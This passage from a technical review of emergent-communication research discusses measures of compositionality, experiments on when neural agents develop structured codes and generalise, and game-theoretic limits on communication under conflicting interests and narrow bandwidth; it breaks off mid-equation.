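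A real network has to learn that expectation from the data, and every wrong prediction along the way adds to the description length. The estimate of K(Z|W) is therefore usually too high, and C too low. The size of the error depends on the network's design, the training settings and the number of examples, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same language. A network that learns the shifted code slowly would make that code look more arbitrary than it is.

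### Emergent languages with and without iterated learning

In 2024, Elmoznino and colleagues applied the method to agents that played a game of identifying objects that had several symbolic attributes. They trained some agents in the ordinary way and others with iterated learning, in which each generation first learns the previous generation's language. After training, they collected the sender's message for every possible object and estimated C. They did five runs for each training method.

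The languages from ordinary training had a C of 1, the minimum. Those from iterated learning scored higher because a network needed far fewer bits to learn their meanings. Topographic similarity ranked the two methods in the same order, but none of its values marks an arbitrary code as clearly as a C of 1 does.

Elmoznino and colleagues interpret the score of 1 as showing that the mapping from messages to objects was entirely arbitrary. The estimate supports the slightly weaker conclusion that their network learned no regularity it could use to predict new objects. The result also does not mean that ordinary training always produces arbitrary codes. Chaabouni and colleagues' 2020 experiments did not use iterated learning, and in one setting the successful codes ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

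The advantage of iterated learning is also partly built into the measure, because iterated learning favours languages that a new network can learn from examples, and prequential coding measures how quickly a new network learns them. The agreement with topographic similarity is more independent evidence, since that measure does not involve training a network.

The researchers also tried the method on human languages. They took English captions for photographs, used a model to translate them into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, and used vectors from a multilingual language model as the meanings. They assumed that K(Z) was equal for all five languages, so they could compare only relative scores. The compositionality scores were nearly equal, with Japanese slightly higher than the rest. Topographic similarity was close to zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese. The similar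 compositionality scores are weak evidence about the languages themselves, because the captions in the other four languages were machine translations of the English ones.

### Artificial languages with known structure

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on artificial languages they built, calculating C from the programs that generated them to avoid estimation errors. In the simplest kind, every word has a list of numbers, and joining the lists of a sentence's words end to end gives the sentence's meaning. In a variant, blocks of two or more words have their own lists, as idioms have their own meanings. With ten words, blocks of two require a table of 100 entries instead of 10. In the most elaborate kind, a grammar groups the words into phrases, and each grammatical rule has its own way of combining their meanings. The researchers changed one feature at a time and compared C with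 topographic similarity.

| Change | C | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences, with meanings of the same size | Rises | Falls |
| Larger vocabulary | Rises steeply, then falls | Falls from a maximum at one word |
| More numbers per word | Falls | Rises |
| Larger blocks with their own meanings | Falls | Falls |
| More grammatical rules | Falls | Falls loosely, with much more noise |

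Topographic similarity fails most clearly on vocabulary size. It was highest for a language with only one word, which can express nothing if all its sentences have the same length. (Strictly, a correlation is undefined when all the sentences are identical.) C peaks at a moderate vocabulary size, where sentences can express many meanings and most of that variety comes from combining words. Topographic similarity also fell as sentences got longer, even though one-word sentences have no parts to combine.

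Other rows are less decisive. When each word is represented by more numbers, C falls because the word table grows while the number of possible combinations stays the same. Elmoznino and colleagues find this intuitive because the extra variety comes from the words and not from how they combine. One could also argue that the language is exactly as compositional as before, because the rule has not changed. The tests show that the definition matches the intuitions of Elmoznino and colleagues where topographic similarity often does not, but they provide no independent standard for choosing between the two measures.

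### Word-like structure from easy prediction

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, connect compositional structure to a quantity that one can calculate without knowing what any message means. Imagine a long stream of messages with a marker between them. The predictive information E is the mutual information between the past and the future of the stream, or the least one has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. It is also a sum:

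$$E = I(\text{past};\text{future}) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(h_n - h)$$

Here h_n is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the previous n − 1 symbols, and h is the uncertainty that remains given an unlimited past. E is low if a few recent symbols are enough to make the best possible prediction.

In one of their simulations, the meanings were the outcomes of three independent weighted coins, and each message had three letters from a two-letter alphabet. A code with one letter for each coin had a predictive information of 2 bits, while one arbitrary code had 2.17 bits. Of all the codes that gave each of the eight outcomes its own message, only those with one letter per coin had the minimum predictive information.

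The 2 bits come from the marker, since the stream repeats in cycles of four symbols and tracking the position in the cycle takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the one-letter-per-coin code, the letters are independent, so earlier letters do not help predict later ones. Dependence between letters in the arbitrary code adds 0.17 bits.

The result changes if two of the coins land the same way often enough. The best code then gives that pair an arbitrary two-letter word and the remaining coin its own letter. Futrell and Hahn suggest that this is why "cat" has no separate parts for fur and whiskers, while the plural "-s" is separate. A cat's features nearly always occur together, but the number of cats varies independently of them. In another simulation, the codes with the lowest predictive information kept each word's letters next to each other.

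Human languages fit the theory fairly well. In all 61 languages tested with word lists in phonetic form, real words had lower predictive information than versions with the sounds rearranged. In English, the figures were 6.91 bits for real words and 8.34 bits for rearranged ones. Noun endings in five languages and adjective-noun pairs in twelve also mostly had lower values than scrambled versions, and the effect was weakest for Latin noun endings.

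The evidence on word order is more mixed. Futrell and Hahn found that the orders of determiner, numeral, adjective and noun with lower predictive information are more common across languages (r = −0.69 using German word frequencies). According to the supplement to *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, the correlation was about as strong with English and Spanish frequencies, but only −0.32 with Czech and −0.06 with Latin. They attribute the Czech result to a shortage of determiners in the texts, and the Latin result to an unusual collection of texts that includes much poetry.

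For the 16 objects at the start, predictive information (E) is no better than message entropy at distinguishing the compositional code from the arbitrary one. Futrell and Hahn prove that for one-to-one codes with two-symbol messages and a separate set of symbols for each position, minimising E amounts to minimising the mutual information between the two symbols. When all 16 messages are equally likely, that mutual information is zero for every code, so E is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for both codes. Their E differs only when some objects are more common than others. If the four colours have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the shapes independently have the same, E stays at 1.58 bits for the compositional code and rises to 1.68 for the arbitrary one. Many emergent-language games use equally likely inputs, which would hide this difference.

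Unlike description length, predictive information depends only on how often each message occurs, not on which meaning it expresses, so a low value is not enough to show that a code is compositional. A sender that ignored the object and chose both symbols at random would also reach the minimum of 1.58 bits. Predictive information should be compared only between codes that identify the objects equally well, so Futrell and Hahn consider only one-to-one codes. Even then, the vocabulary has to be smaller than the number of meanings for a low value to indicate compositionality. With 16 symbols, the sender could name each object with the first symbol and always send the same second symbol. This code would have the lowest possible predictive information, because the two symbols share no information, but it would have no compositional structure.

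## What makes a compositional language arise, and whether it generalises

In most games, a compositional code is one of many that work equally well, and agents often settle on a different one. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* lists conditions that seem to make composition more likely, such as the format of the inputs and the capacity of the agents and the channel. Researchers usually want a compositional code because it should help agents generalise. Agents that can say "blue" and "square" should be able to describe a blue square the first time they see one. Researchers disagree about whether agents need a compositional code to generalise in this way.

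### A small vocabulary and no memory

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two agents talk for two rounds. The answerer saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. The questioner had to find out two of these attributes, such as colour and shape. In each round, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The experimenters trained the agents on 80% of the 64 objects and tested them on the rest. In all three settings in the table, the questioner was always right about the training objects.

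| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object, so new objects had no agreed pair. With 12 answer symbols, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it wanted. The answerer's two symbols jointly picked out one of the 16 combinations, and the second symbol meant nothing without the first. Each question stood for one attribute, and each answer for one value of it, only in the last setting.

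In the last setting, the agents have almost no alternative to a compositional code. Suppose the questioner chooses both questions based only on the task. Two answers with four possible values each can distinguish 16 cases, which is the number of combinations of two attributes, so the answers cannot depend on anything else. With only three questions to choose from, the colour-shape task and the shape-style task must have one question in common. The answer to that question can depend only on shape, the attribute the two tasks share. The same reasoning applies to colour and style, so the compositional code is the only perfect one.

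The experiment therefore shows that agents can find a compositional code when few other codes would work, but not that they prefer one. It also can't separate the effects of vocabulary and memory, because the experimenters reduced both at once. The test was also small, with 78 cases made from 13 objects (a fifth of the total) and six ordered pairs of attributes to ask about.

### Room in the channel and the size of the networks

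Reducing the number of available messages can rule out a compositional code rather than favour it. In the game of Resnick and colleagues, the sender used binary digits to describe objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values. There are a million such objects, so an arbitrary code needs 20 digits. A compositional code with separate digits for each attribute needs four per attribute, or 24 in total. If the objects are equally likely, both codes have an entropy of 19.9 bits, but a 20-digit channel is too short for the compositional code.

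In 2020 experiments, Resnick and colleagues varied the size of the networks and the message length, which ranged from 19 to 25 digits. No network solved the task with 20 digits or fewer. Larger networks could solve it with slightly fewer than 24 digits, which requires a non-compositional code. With 24 digits, networks of every size above about 72,000 parameters reached a perfectly compositional code in their best runs.

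Resnick and colleagues also expected an upper limit on network size, since a large enough network can memorise its training data and doesn't need structure. One run with 971,400 parameters did memorise, getting every training object right and every validation object wrong. But such runs were rare, and they found no size above which structure disappeared, even with 1.5 million parameters.

Later work on ordinary networks makes such a limit look less likely. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that increasing data and network size was enough for networks to generalise across tasks with a shared compositional structure, as long as the training tasks adequately covered the range of possible tasks.

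### Teaching the code to new receivers

In 2015, Kirby and colleagues argued that the structure of human language comes from the combined pressures of learning, which favours languages that compress well, and communication, which favours languages that keep meanings apart. Using one message for all 16 coloured shapes from earlier takes almost no bits to write down but conveys nothing. The compositional code conveys as much as the arbitrary one and has a much shorter description, so it does well under both pressures.

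Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested whether neural agents learn compositional languages more easily. Each object had one of eight colours and one of four shapes, each message had two symbols, and the receiver had to pick the target out of five candidates. They wrote a perfectly compositional language by hand and made 100 scrambled versions of it. New receivers learned the compositional language much faster than the scrambled ones.

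They then let languages emerge under two conditions. In one, a sender trained with the same receiver for 300,000 steps. In the other, they replaced the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 steps, so the sender had to teach its language 50 times. Pairs in both conditions succeeded about 97% of the time. Average topographic similarity over 1,000 runs rose to 0.59 with replacements and fell to 0.51 without them. The languages that emerged without replacements also became harder to teach as training went on.

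The effect is reliable but modest. Even without replacements, the languages were far more structured than the scrambled ones, whose topographic similarity averaged 0.13. Topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56 when the experimenters replaced ten receivers one after another, but rose to 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once. Li and Bowling had expected a varied population to strengthen the pressure. A sender with ten receivers of different ages may have less reason to change because some of them will always understand it already.

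In these experiments the sender never changed. In iterated learning, a new sender also has to learn the language from an old one, and Ren and colleagues built a neural version of this in 2020. *CtD* counts both papers among the first to apply the idea to emergent communication. Elmoznino and colleagues found higher compositionality scores after iterated learning, which is consistent with these results.

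### The two parts of the loss

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that ordinary training already puts pressure on languages to be easy to learn, and explained why this pressure often fails to produce structure. In a reconstruction game, the sender sees input x and sends message m with probability S(m|x), and the receiver sees m and assigns probability R(x|m) to x. The loss is the average of −log₂ R(x|m).

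For any given sender, there is a best possible receiver, which follows Bayes' rule:

$$p(x|m)=\frac{p(x)\,S(m|x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,S(m|x')}$$

One can add and subtract its logarithm without changing the loss:

$$-\log_2 R(x|m) = -\log_2 p(x|m) + \log_2\frac{p(x|m)}{R(x|m)}$$

Averaging over inputs and messages turns the first part into a conditional entropy and the second into a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

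$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 R(x|m)\right] = H(x|m) + \mathbb{E}_m\left[D_{KL}\big(p(x|m)\,\|\,R(x|m)\big)\right]$$

Rita and colleagues call these the information loss and the co-adaptation loss. The information loss depends only on the sender and is zero when every input has its own message. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the receiver is from the best possible one. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs. If each has its own message but the receiver gives the right input a probability of only 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, all of it co-adaptation loss. If the sender uses one message for inputs 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4, and the receiver is the best possible, the loss is again 1 bit, but all of it is information loss.

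An arbitrary code and a compositional code can both reduce the information loss to zero, so only the co-adaptation loss pushes the sender towards structure. It rewards messages that the receiver can interpret at its current stage of learning, and this reward disappears once the receiver has learned to interpret messages about the training inputs.

The researchers trained agents on 4,000 objects from a set of a million, each with six attributes that could take ten values. They estimated the two losses by training an extra receiver until it fitted the sender's messages. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. Yet removing the co-adaptation term from the sender's objective lowered generalisation by 15 percentage points.

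The remedy was to keep the receiver from overfitting. After every update to the sender, the experimenters trained a new receiver, either for a fixed number of steps or until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. They also tried methods that needed less computation because they restrained the receiver without replacing it. The table shows the results. To measure generalisation, they trained a new receiver on the finished language and averaged its accuracy over the attributes of new objects, so random guessing would score 0.10.

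| Receiver during training | Generalisation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as usual | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on large weights, no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| New after each update, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| New after each update, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 |

When the receiver trained for a fixed number of steps, 50 to 250 worked well. Longer training led to languages that generalised poorly, even though the fresh receiver used in the test had not overfitted, so the problem was in the language itself. Restraining the sender in the same way did not help as much.

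In these runs, generalisation and topographic similarity rose and fell together, but with photographs they did not. When agents trained on a hundredth of a collection of celebrity faces, early stopping raised generalisation from 0.39 to 0.69 without a matching rise in topographic similarity. Topographic similarity may be a poor measure for images, as Rita and colleagues suggest, or better generalisation on images may not come from composition.

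### Generalisation without a compositional code

Two years earlier, Chaabouni and colleagues had found no link between compositionality and generalisation. Their agents played a reconstruction game with two to four attributes of 4 to 100 values each, and 10% of the combinations were held back for testing. With enough possible inputs, the agents described new combinations almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the number of possible inputs and test accuracy was 0.86. The result held when the variety of combinations grew but the number of training examples did not. This suggests that Kottur and colleagues' 64 objects were too few for a fair test of generalisation.

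The agents also needed spare messages. In games with at least 625 inputs, the smallest channel with which they learned the game had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as inputs. A perfectly compositional code would not have needed any spare messages.

Chaabouni and colleagues then compared test accuracy with topographic similarity and the two disentanglement measures in 141 settings. Accuracy correlated significantly with at least one of the three measures in only four settings, about as many as chance would produce at their 1% threshold. But they usually ran only ten pairs of agents per setting. With ten pairs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant, so these tests would miss a moderate link. More convincing evidence against a link comes from the setting mentioned earlier, where positional disentanglement varied widely even among languages with test accuracy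 above 98%.

A compositional code seemed to be enough for generalisation, though it was not necessary. Of the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% reached a test accuracy above 0.80. The share was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and only 11% for topographic similarity.

Compositional codes had a clearer advantage with new learners. Chaabouni and colleagues stopped training senders whose languages generalised well, then trained new receivers on their messages. The rank correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, 0.71 for receivers a tenth of the size, and 0.35 for a different type of network. They concluded that composition may arise by chance but is then more likely to survive, because others pick it up easily.

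Even this advantage depends on the learner and the task. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni wrote languages by hand to control their structure exactly. Networks learned some non-compositional languages as fast as compositional ones or faster, and generalised as well or better. They suggest that researchers should perhaps stop aiming for compositionality and aim directly for languages that are quick to learn and generalise well.

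### Variation that hides structure

It is hard to see how a receiver could understand a new message if its meaning did not follow from its parts. In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023), Conklin and Smith argue that the codes that agents develop are compositional, but irregular in the way human languages are. For example, English has several words for liking someone, "bank" has several meanings, "went" combines an action and a tense, and Basque allows more than one word order. All of these would lower a language's score on measures that define compositionality as one symbol per meaning in a fixed position.

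They introduced a measure for each of these four kinds of variation, with 0 for a perfectly regular language and values near 1 for a random one. The measure of synonymy, for instance, takes a meaning a, such as Ollie as the subject of a sentence, and finds the position in the message where the character c is most predictable:

$$\text{synonymy}(a)=\min_p\frac{H(c_p\,|\,a)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here n is the number of available characters. With 26 characters, a language that expresses Ollie as A half the time and as B the other half scores 1/4.70, or 0.21.

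The agents described 15,625 simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb and an object, in up to six characters. Networks of three sizes, with 20 runs for each size, were right about 97% to 98% of the time on new sentences. On a harder test, with combinations chosen to be unlike the training data, they averaged 73% to 82%. The average of the four variation measures was 0.50 for the smallest networks and 0.69 for the largest, against 0.99 for a random code. Topographic similarity was 0.21 for the smallest networks and 0.14 for the largest. These scores are low, but they should be compared with 0.62, the score of a perfectly regular language in this game, rather than with 1. Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), reprints the study.

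Early in training, more regular languages generalised better. This relation later faded, which could explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found no correlation among fully trained agents. When nearly every language generalises almost perfectly, regularity can predict little of the difference between them. Rita and colleagues instead attribute the lack of correlation to the narrow range of topographic similarity that ordinary training produces. That explanation fits Rita and colleagues' own runs better than those of Chaabouni and colleagues, whose languages varied widely in structure but very little in accuracy.

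Larger networks developed more variable languages but did not generalise significantly better or worse. Limited capacity may therefore make a code more regular, but it may not be necessary for generalisation. Resnick and colleagues had described the codes of some larger networks as non-compositional, but Conklin and Smith would call them variable.

Part of the dispute is about what "compositional" means. Conklin and Smith treat generalisation as the sign that a language is compositional, so their claim that these languages are compositional follows from the definition once the agents generalise. The independent evidence is that the codes were much more regular than random ones. In the most variable code of the smallest networks, verbs tended to come first, subjects in the middle and objects last. But if a sender is deterministic, its choice between two "synonyms" must depend on the rest of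 the sentence, whereas the symbols of a fully compositional code would mean the same in every context. Both sides agree that agents can generalise with codes that are somewhat regular but fall well short of one symbol per meaning.

The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) agrees with Conklin and Smith and concludes that there was probably never a real mismatch between people and neural agents. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which small networks and the large language model GPT-3 learned more structured languages more easily, as people had in an earlier study.

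### Learning the parts first

*CtD* (2026) obtains nearly perfect composition by training agents to name single features before they describe whole targets. In the first step, the sender sees several targets that share a feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and has to send a single symbol for that feature. The symbols are vectors in a learned codebook. In the second step, the sender describes targets with several symbols from that codebook. The tests use only combinations that did not occur in training.

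| Inputs | Second step only | Both steps | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with five attributes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Images of two handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| QR codes of objects with five attributes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The figures are the agents' accuracy on new combinations. The last column is the most striking, because these agents had never practised combining symbols. For the objects with five attributes, every symbol matched one attribute value, but positional disentanglement was only 0.05 because the order of the symbols carried no meaning. Showing the sender one target at a time in the first step reduced the compositionality scores almost to chance. With several targets, a single symbol has to stand for what they share, so it cannot just name one object.

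The experimenters chose the concepts, grouped the targets by them, and set the vocabulary and message length to match, so the agents did not discover which parts to use. Results on everyday photographs were less clear.

In a QR code, by contrast, changing one attribute changes the pattern of the whole image. Agents that skipped the first step still identified new combinations 98% of the time, even though their messages had almost no compositional structure. This supports Chaabouni and colleagues' finding that generalisation does not require a compositional language, although picking out a target among candidates is easier than reconstructing it.

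### When some meanings are more common

Most of these experiments made all inputs equally likely. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) studied iterated learning when some meanings are more common than others. Meanings and messages were both strings of 16 binary digits, which gives 65,536 possible meanings. In each generation, a new pupil learned from only 320 of its teacher's messages and also practised by itself, turning meanings into messages and back. When all meanings were equally likely, the languages became fully compositional and stable within about 20 generations.

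The researchers then made some meanings more common than others, with frequencies that fall off roughly as word frequencies do. The languages still became compositional and stable after about 30 generations. The most common meanings were the last to follow the general pattern. The most common one makes up roughly one draw in twelve, so a pupil sees it often enough to memorise its message as a whole. Pupils rarely see any given uncommon meaning, so its message survives only if they can work it out from the rest of the language. De Ponte and colleagues compare this to English verbs, where the very common "to be" is irregular and the rarer "to research" is regular.

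The outcome was very different when they applied the inequality to single digits. The most common digit was 1 in half of the meanings, the next in a quarter, and the rarest in one out of 32. Pupils almost never reproduced their teacher's language exactly, and the compositionality score stayed around 0.4. They learned reliable symbols for the most common digits, but only about ten of the 320 examples would contain a 1 for the rarest digit, which is little to learn from. The measure of stability makes the failure look somewhat worse than it would be in use, since it counts all 65,536 meanings equally, including those that rarely come up.

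### Few bits and structure

A pressure for low entropy cannot by itself favour a compositional code over an arbitrary one that distinguishes the same inputs, because both have the same entropy. If the pressure comes from a very narrow channel, it can even rule out the compositional code, as with the 20 binary digits in Resnick and colleagues' game.

The same is true when a penalty on bits forces the sender to leave something out. Suppose the sender can use only 2 bits for the 16 coloured shapes, and has four messages that each cover four objects. There are 2,627,625 ways to divide the objects into four such groups, and only two of them sort the objects by colour or by shape. All these divisions have an entropy of 2 bits and do equally well in a discrimination game with random distractors. But if the receiver is scored on how many attributes it gets right, a code that gives the colour averages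 1.25, while a code in which no two objects in a group share a colour or a shape averages 0.5. This scoring therefore favours the structured code, even though both codes use the same number of bits.

There is little evidence from agents trained with an explicit penalty on information. *CtD* notes that Tucker and colleagues used such a penalty but did not measure composition. It also cites a 2022 study of beta-VAEs, which use the same kind of penalty, in which Xu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made networks worse at generalising to new combinations. Replacing the receiver or stopping its training early did increase structure in experiments by Li and Bowling and by Rita and colleagues. Both methods act on how easily a receiver can learn the code, which depends on the code's description length rather than its entropy.

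## Cooperation, conflicting interests and limited bandwidth

In nearly all the games described so far, the sender and receiver earned the same reward, and the task set the minimum number of bits the sender had to convey. When their interests conflict, that conflict also sets a maximum, because the receiver cannot trust every distinction the sender might draw.

### How a bias limits the number of signals

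Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In the standard example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. The sender wants the receiver to pick the state plus a fixed bias b, and loses the square of the distance between the number picked and this target. For example, the sender could be an adviser who always wants a slightly larger budget than the project needs.

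The messages are cheap talk, which *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* defines by three properties: there is no penalty for sending messages, they do not commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check them.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the receiver takes exact reports at face value. In state 0.40, the sender would report 0.45. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would then add more, and exact reports would lose their meaning. Vague reports can keep their meaning when the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state and the receiver picks the middle of that interval.

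This is stable only if a sender exactly on the boundary between two intervals is indifferent between the two messages. The number it prefers, the boundary plus b, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has width w₁ and the upper one w₂, the halfway point is (w₂ − w₁)/4 above the boundary, so w₂ = w₁ + 4b. Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the narrowest has width w, their widths add up to

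$$N w + 2N(N-1)\,b = 1$$

Since w must be positive, N signals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The table shows the most informative code for several biases. The error is the root mean square distance between the receiver's number and the state.

| Bias b | Most signals | Message entropy, bits | Receiver's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
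| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

Three messages can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With a bias of 0.05 they carry only 1.40 bits, because they stand for intervals of states with widths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 and so are not equally common. At a bias of 0.25, the sender and receiver still agree that high states call for higher numbers than low ones, but no informative message is credible.

These figures are upper limits, since codes with fewer signals are also stable, including the one in which the receiver ignores every signal. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the code with the most signals if they had to choose before the sender learned the state. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed mistakes in the original proof that such interval codes exist, so the theorem still holds.

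### Negotiating over peppers and cherries

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested neural agents whose interests only partly agreed. Two agents had to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent had its own private value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. They took turns proposing a split until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they reached the limit of 4 to 10 turns without a deal, neither earned anything.

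In one version, each agent saw the other's proposals. In another, the experimenters hid the proposals and let the agents exchange strings of meaningless symbols, so agents accepted splits without seeing them. Some agents earned only the value of their own items. Others, which the paper calls prosocial, each earned the combined value of both agents' items.

The symbols did not help self-interested agents, which together earned 75% of the highest possible total with symbols and 77% without communication. A proposer whose proposal is hidden gains nothing by leaving anything for the other agent, and these agents took turns getting everything. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated. They did much better when the proposals were visible, with the middle half of results between 81% and 95%. Prosocial agents earned 99% with symbols and 95% without communication.

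To find out what the messages meant, the experimenters trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from them. Chance accuracy was 20%. For prosocial agents, the classifier got 81% of the second agent's values right but only 26% of the first agent's, so the second agent was reporting its values and the first was working out the split. For self-interested agents, the figures were 25% and 21%. The classifier also predicted the accepted split of self-interested agents 94% of the time, but it did equally well without the messages because the proposer always claimed the whole pool.

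Agents with an open channel can also earn a high reward without communicating. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, of which one or five were prosocial. When the single agent was self-interested and could exchange symbols with its partners, it got at least 97% of the reward available to it from the prosocial ones. It did this by exploiting them, without needing to tell them anything. A useful language developed in only one of the settings, where the single agent was prosocial too.

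Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They also suspected that the one-off games were partly responsible for the results, since agents that don't remember earlier rounds cannot punish a lie.

### Targets on a circle

Later work found that full cooperation is not necessary for communication to emerge. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) used a game in which the sender's target is a random point on a circle and the receiver's target is a fixed angle away. The receiver picks a point, and each agent wants it to be close to its own target. Their interests are identical when the angle is 0° and opposed when it is 180°, since at 180° every degree closer to one target is a degree further from the other.

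With standard reinforcement learning, the agents transferred less information as the angle between the two targets grew, and almost none from 120° onwards. At 120°, both agents could still have gained from communicating, because the distances from any point on the shorter arc between the targets to each of them add up to 120°, compared with an average total of 180° for a blind guess.

At smaller angles, the agents communicated more than the interval argument predicts. On a circle, each interval would have to be wider than its neighbour by the same amount all the way round, so the first interval would have to be wider than itself. This is impossible, so no informative code is stable at any angle above 0°. The argument assumes that the agents have finished adjusting to each other, which networks in training may never do. Theory of this kind predicts the direction of the effect better than its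 size.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender's messages change the receiver's actions to the sender's benefit and the receiver's expense. Mutual information between messages and actions is positive in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether each agent does better than it would without messages.

They then returned to the negotiation game. They could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' results for the symbol channel, and found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. After a slight change to the game, self-interested agents did learn to communicate.

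In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), competition between teams led to more informative and more compositional codes. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that this involves no conflict between sender and receiver, since they are on the same team.

Peters (2025) writes in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems* that fully cooperative games still dominate the field and often lead to oversimplified codes, and recommends games with partly shared goals. Such games may well produce new kinds of behaviour. But a conflict of interest by itself lowers the number of bits agents can exchange, so richer codes would have to come from richer tasks.

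### Teams that share a narrow channel

Agents with identical interests may still have to keep their messages short, because the physical channel between them has limited capacity. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) derives a bound on message entropy from this limit. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K distinguishable signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second, so if the agents send n messages per second, each message can carry at most 2B log₂ K / n bits. For example, a channel of 100 hertz with four levels carries at most 400 bits per second, or 40 bits per message if the agents send ten messages per second.

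Their agents send lists of d continuous numbers, which a real system would round to steps of some size Δ. Rounding changes the entropy by log₂ Δ per number, so the full bound is

$$H(m) \le \frac{2B\log_2 K}{n} + d\,\log_2 \Delta$$

For messages made of discrete symbols, the last term drops out.

To keep messages within the bound, Wang and colleagues add a penalty during training. It is the same upper bound on mutual information that VQ-VIB uses, applied here to continuous messages with a Gaussian reference distribution. This does not quite match the theorem, which limits the entropy of the message. If the penalty fell to zero, the messages would be random draws from the reference distribution, carrying no information about the sender's input but using as much bandwidth as before. The variance of the reference distribution is what limits the entropy, since a Gaussian has the highest entropy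 of all distributions with a given variance. Lowering the variance from 10 to 1 lowers this maximum entropy by 1.66 bits per number.

In one test, four slow predators chased two faster prey, and each side had its own messages. The experimenters matched every training method against every other. The table gives the average reward over all five kinds of opponent.

| Training method | As predators | As prey |
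|---|---|---|
| Penalty on information | 29.3 | −9.0 |
| Messages weighted by attention (TarMAC) | 26.2 | −22.5 |
| No limit on messages (MADDPG) | 22.8 | −23.9 |
| Fewer agents allowed to send (GACML) | 20.2 | −19.8 |
| Selected agents send one number each (SchedNet) | 14.5 | −33.7 |

Agents trained with the penalty did better than agents with unlimited messages, and by the end of training the same was true in two StarCraft II battles. Wang and colleagues attribute this to less redundant messages, which make learning faster. The amount of compression mattered, and in a navigation game a variance of 1 worked better than smaller or larger values.

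The evidence on bandwidth limits tightened after training is weaker. The experimenters simulated these limits by shrinking the variance of the messages, and concluded that agents trained with a penalty coped better than agents trained without one. But in the predator game, against the same six kinds of prey, predators under the tightest limit averaged 32.9 if they had trained without the penalty and 26.6 or 21.4 if they had trained with it. Shrinking the variance is also an imperfect way to simulate lost bandwidth, since a receiver may fail only because it was never trained on messages of that scale.

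Real connections often break off partway through a message. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) points out that Wang and colleagues' senders produce all the numbers at once, in no particular order, so the part that arrives may not be the useful part. Its own senders produce the numbers one after another, and training rewards them if the beginning of a message is useful on its own.

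### Several senders and a bound on generalisation

Two papers from May 2026 extend the information bottleneck to networks of agents that each see something different and have different tasks. In *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026) train all agents together to minimise

$$\sum_k \Big(\mathcal{L}_k + \lambda_c\, I(x_k;m_k) - \lambda_t\, I(y_k;m_{-k})\Big)$$

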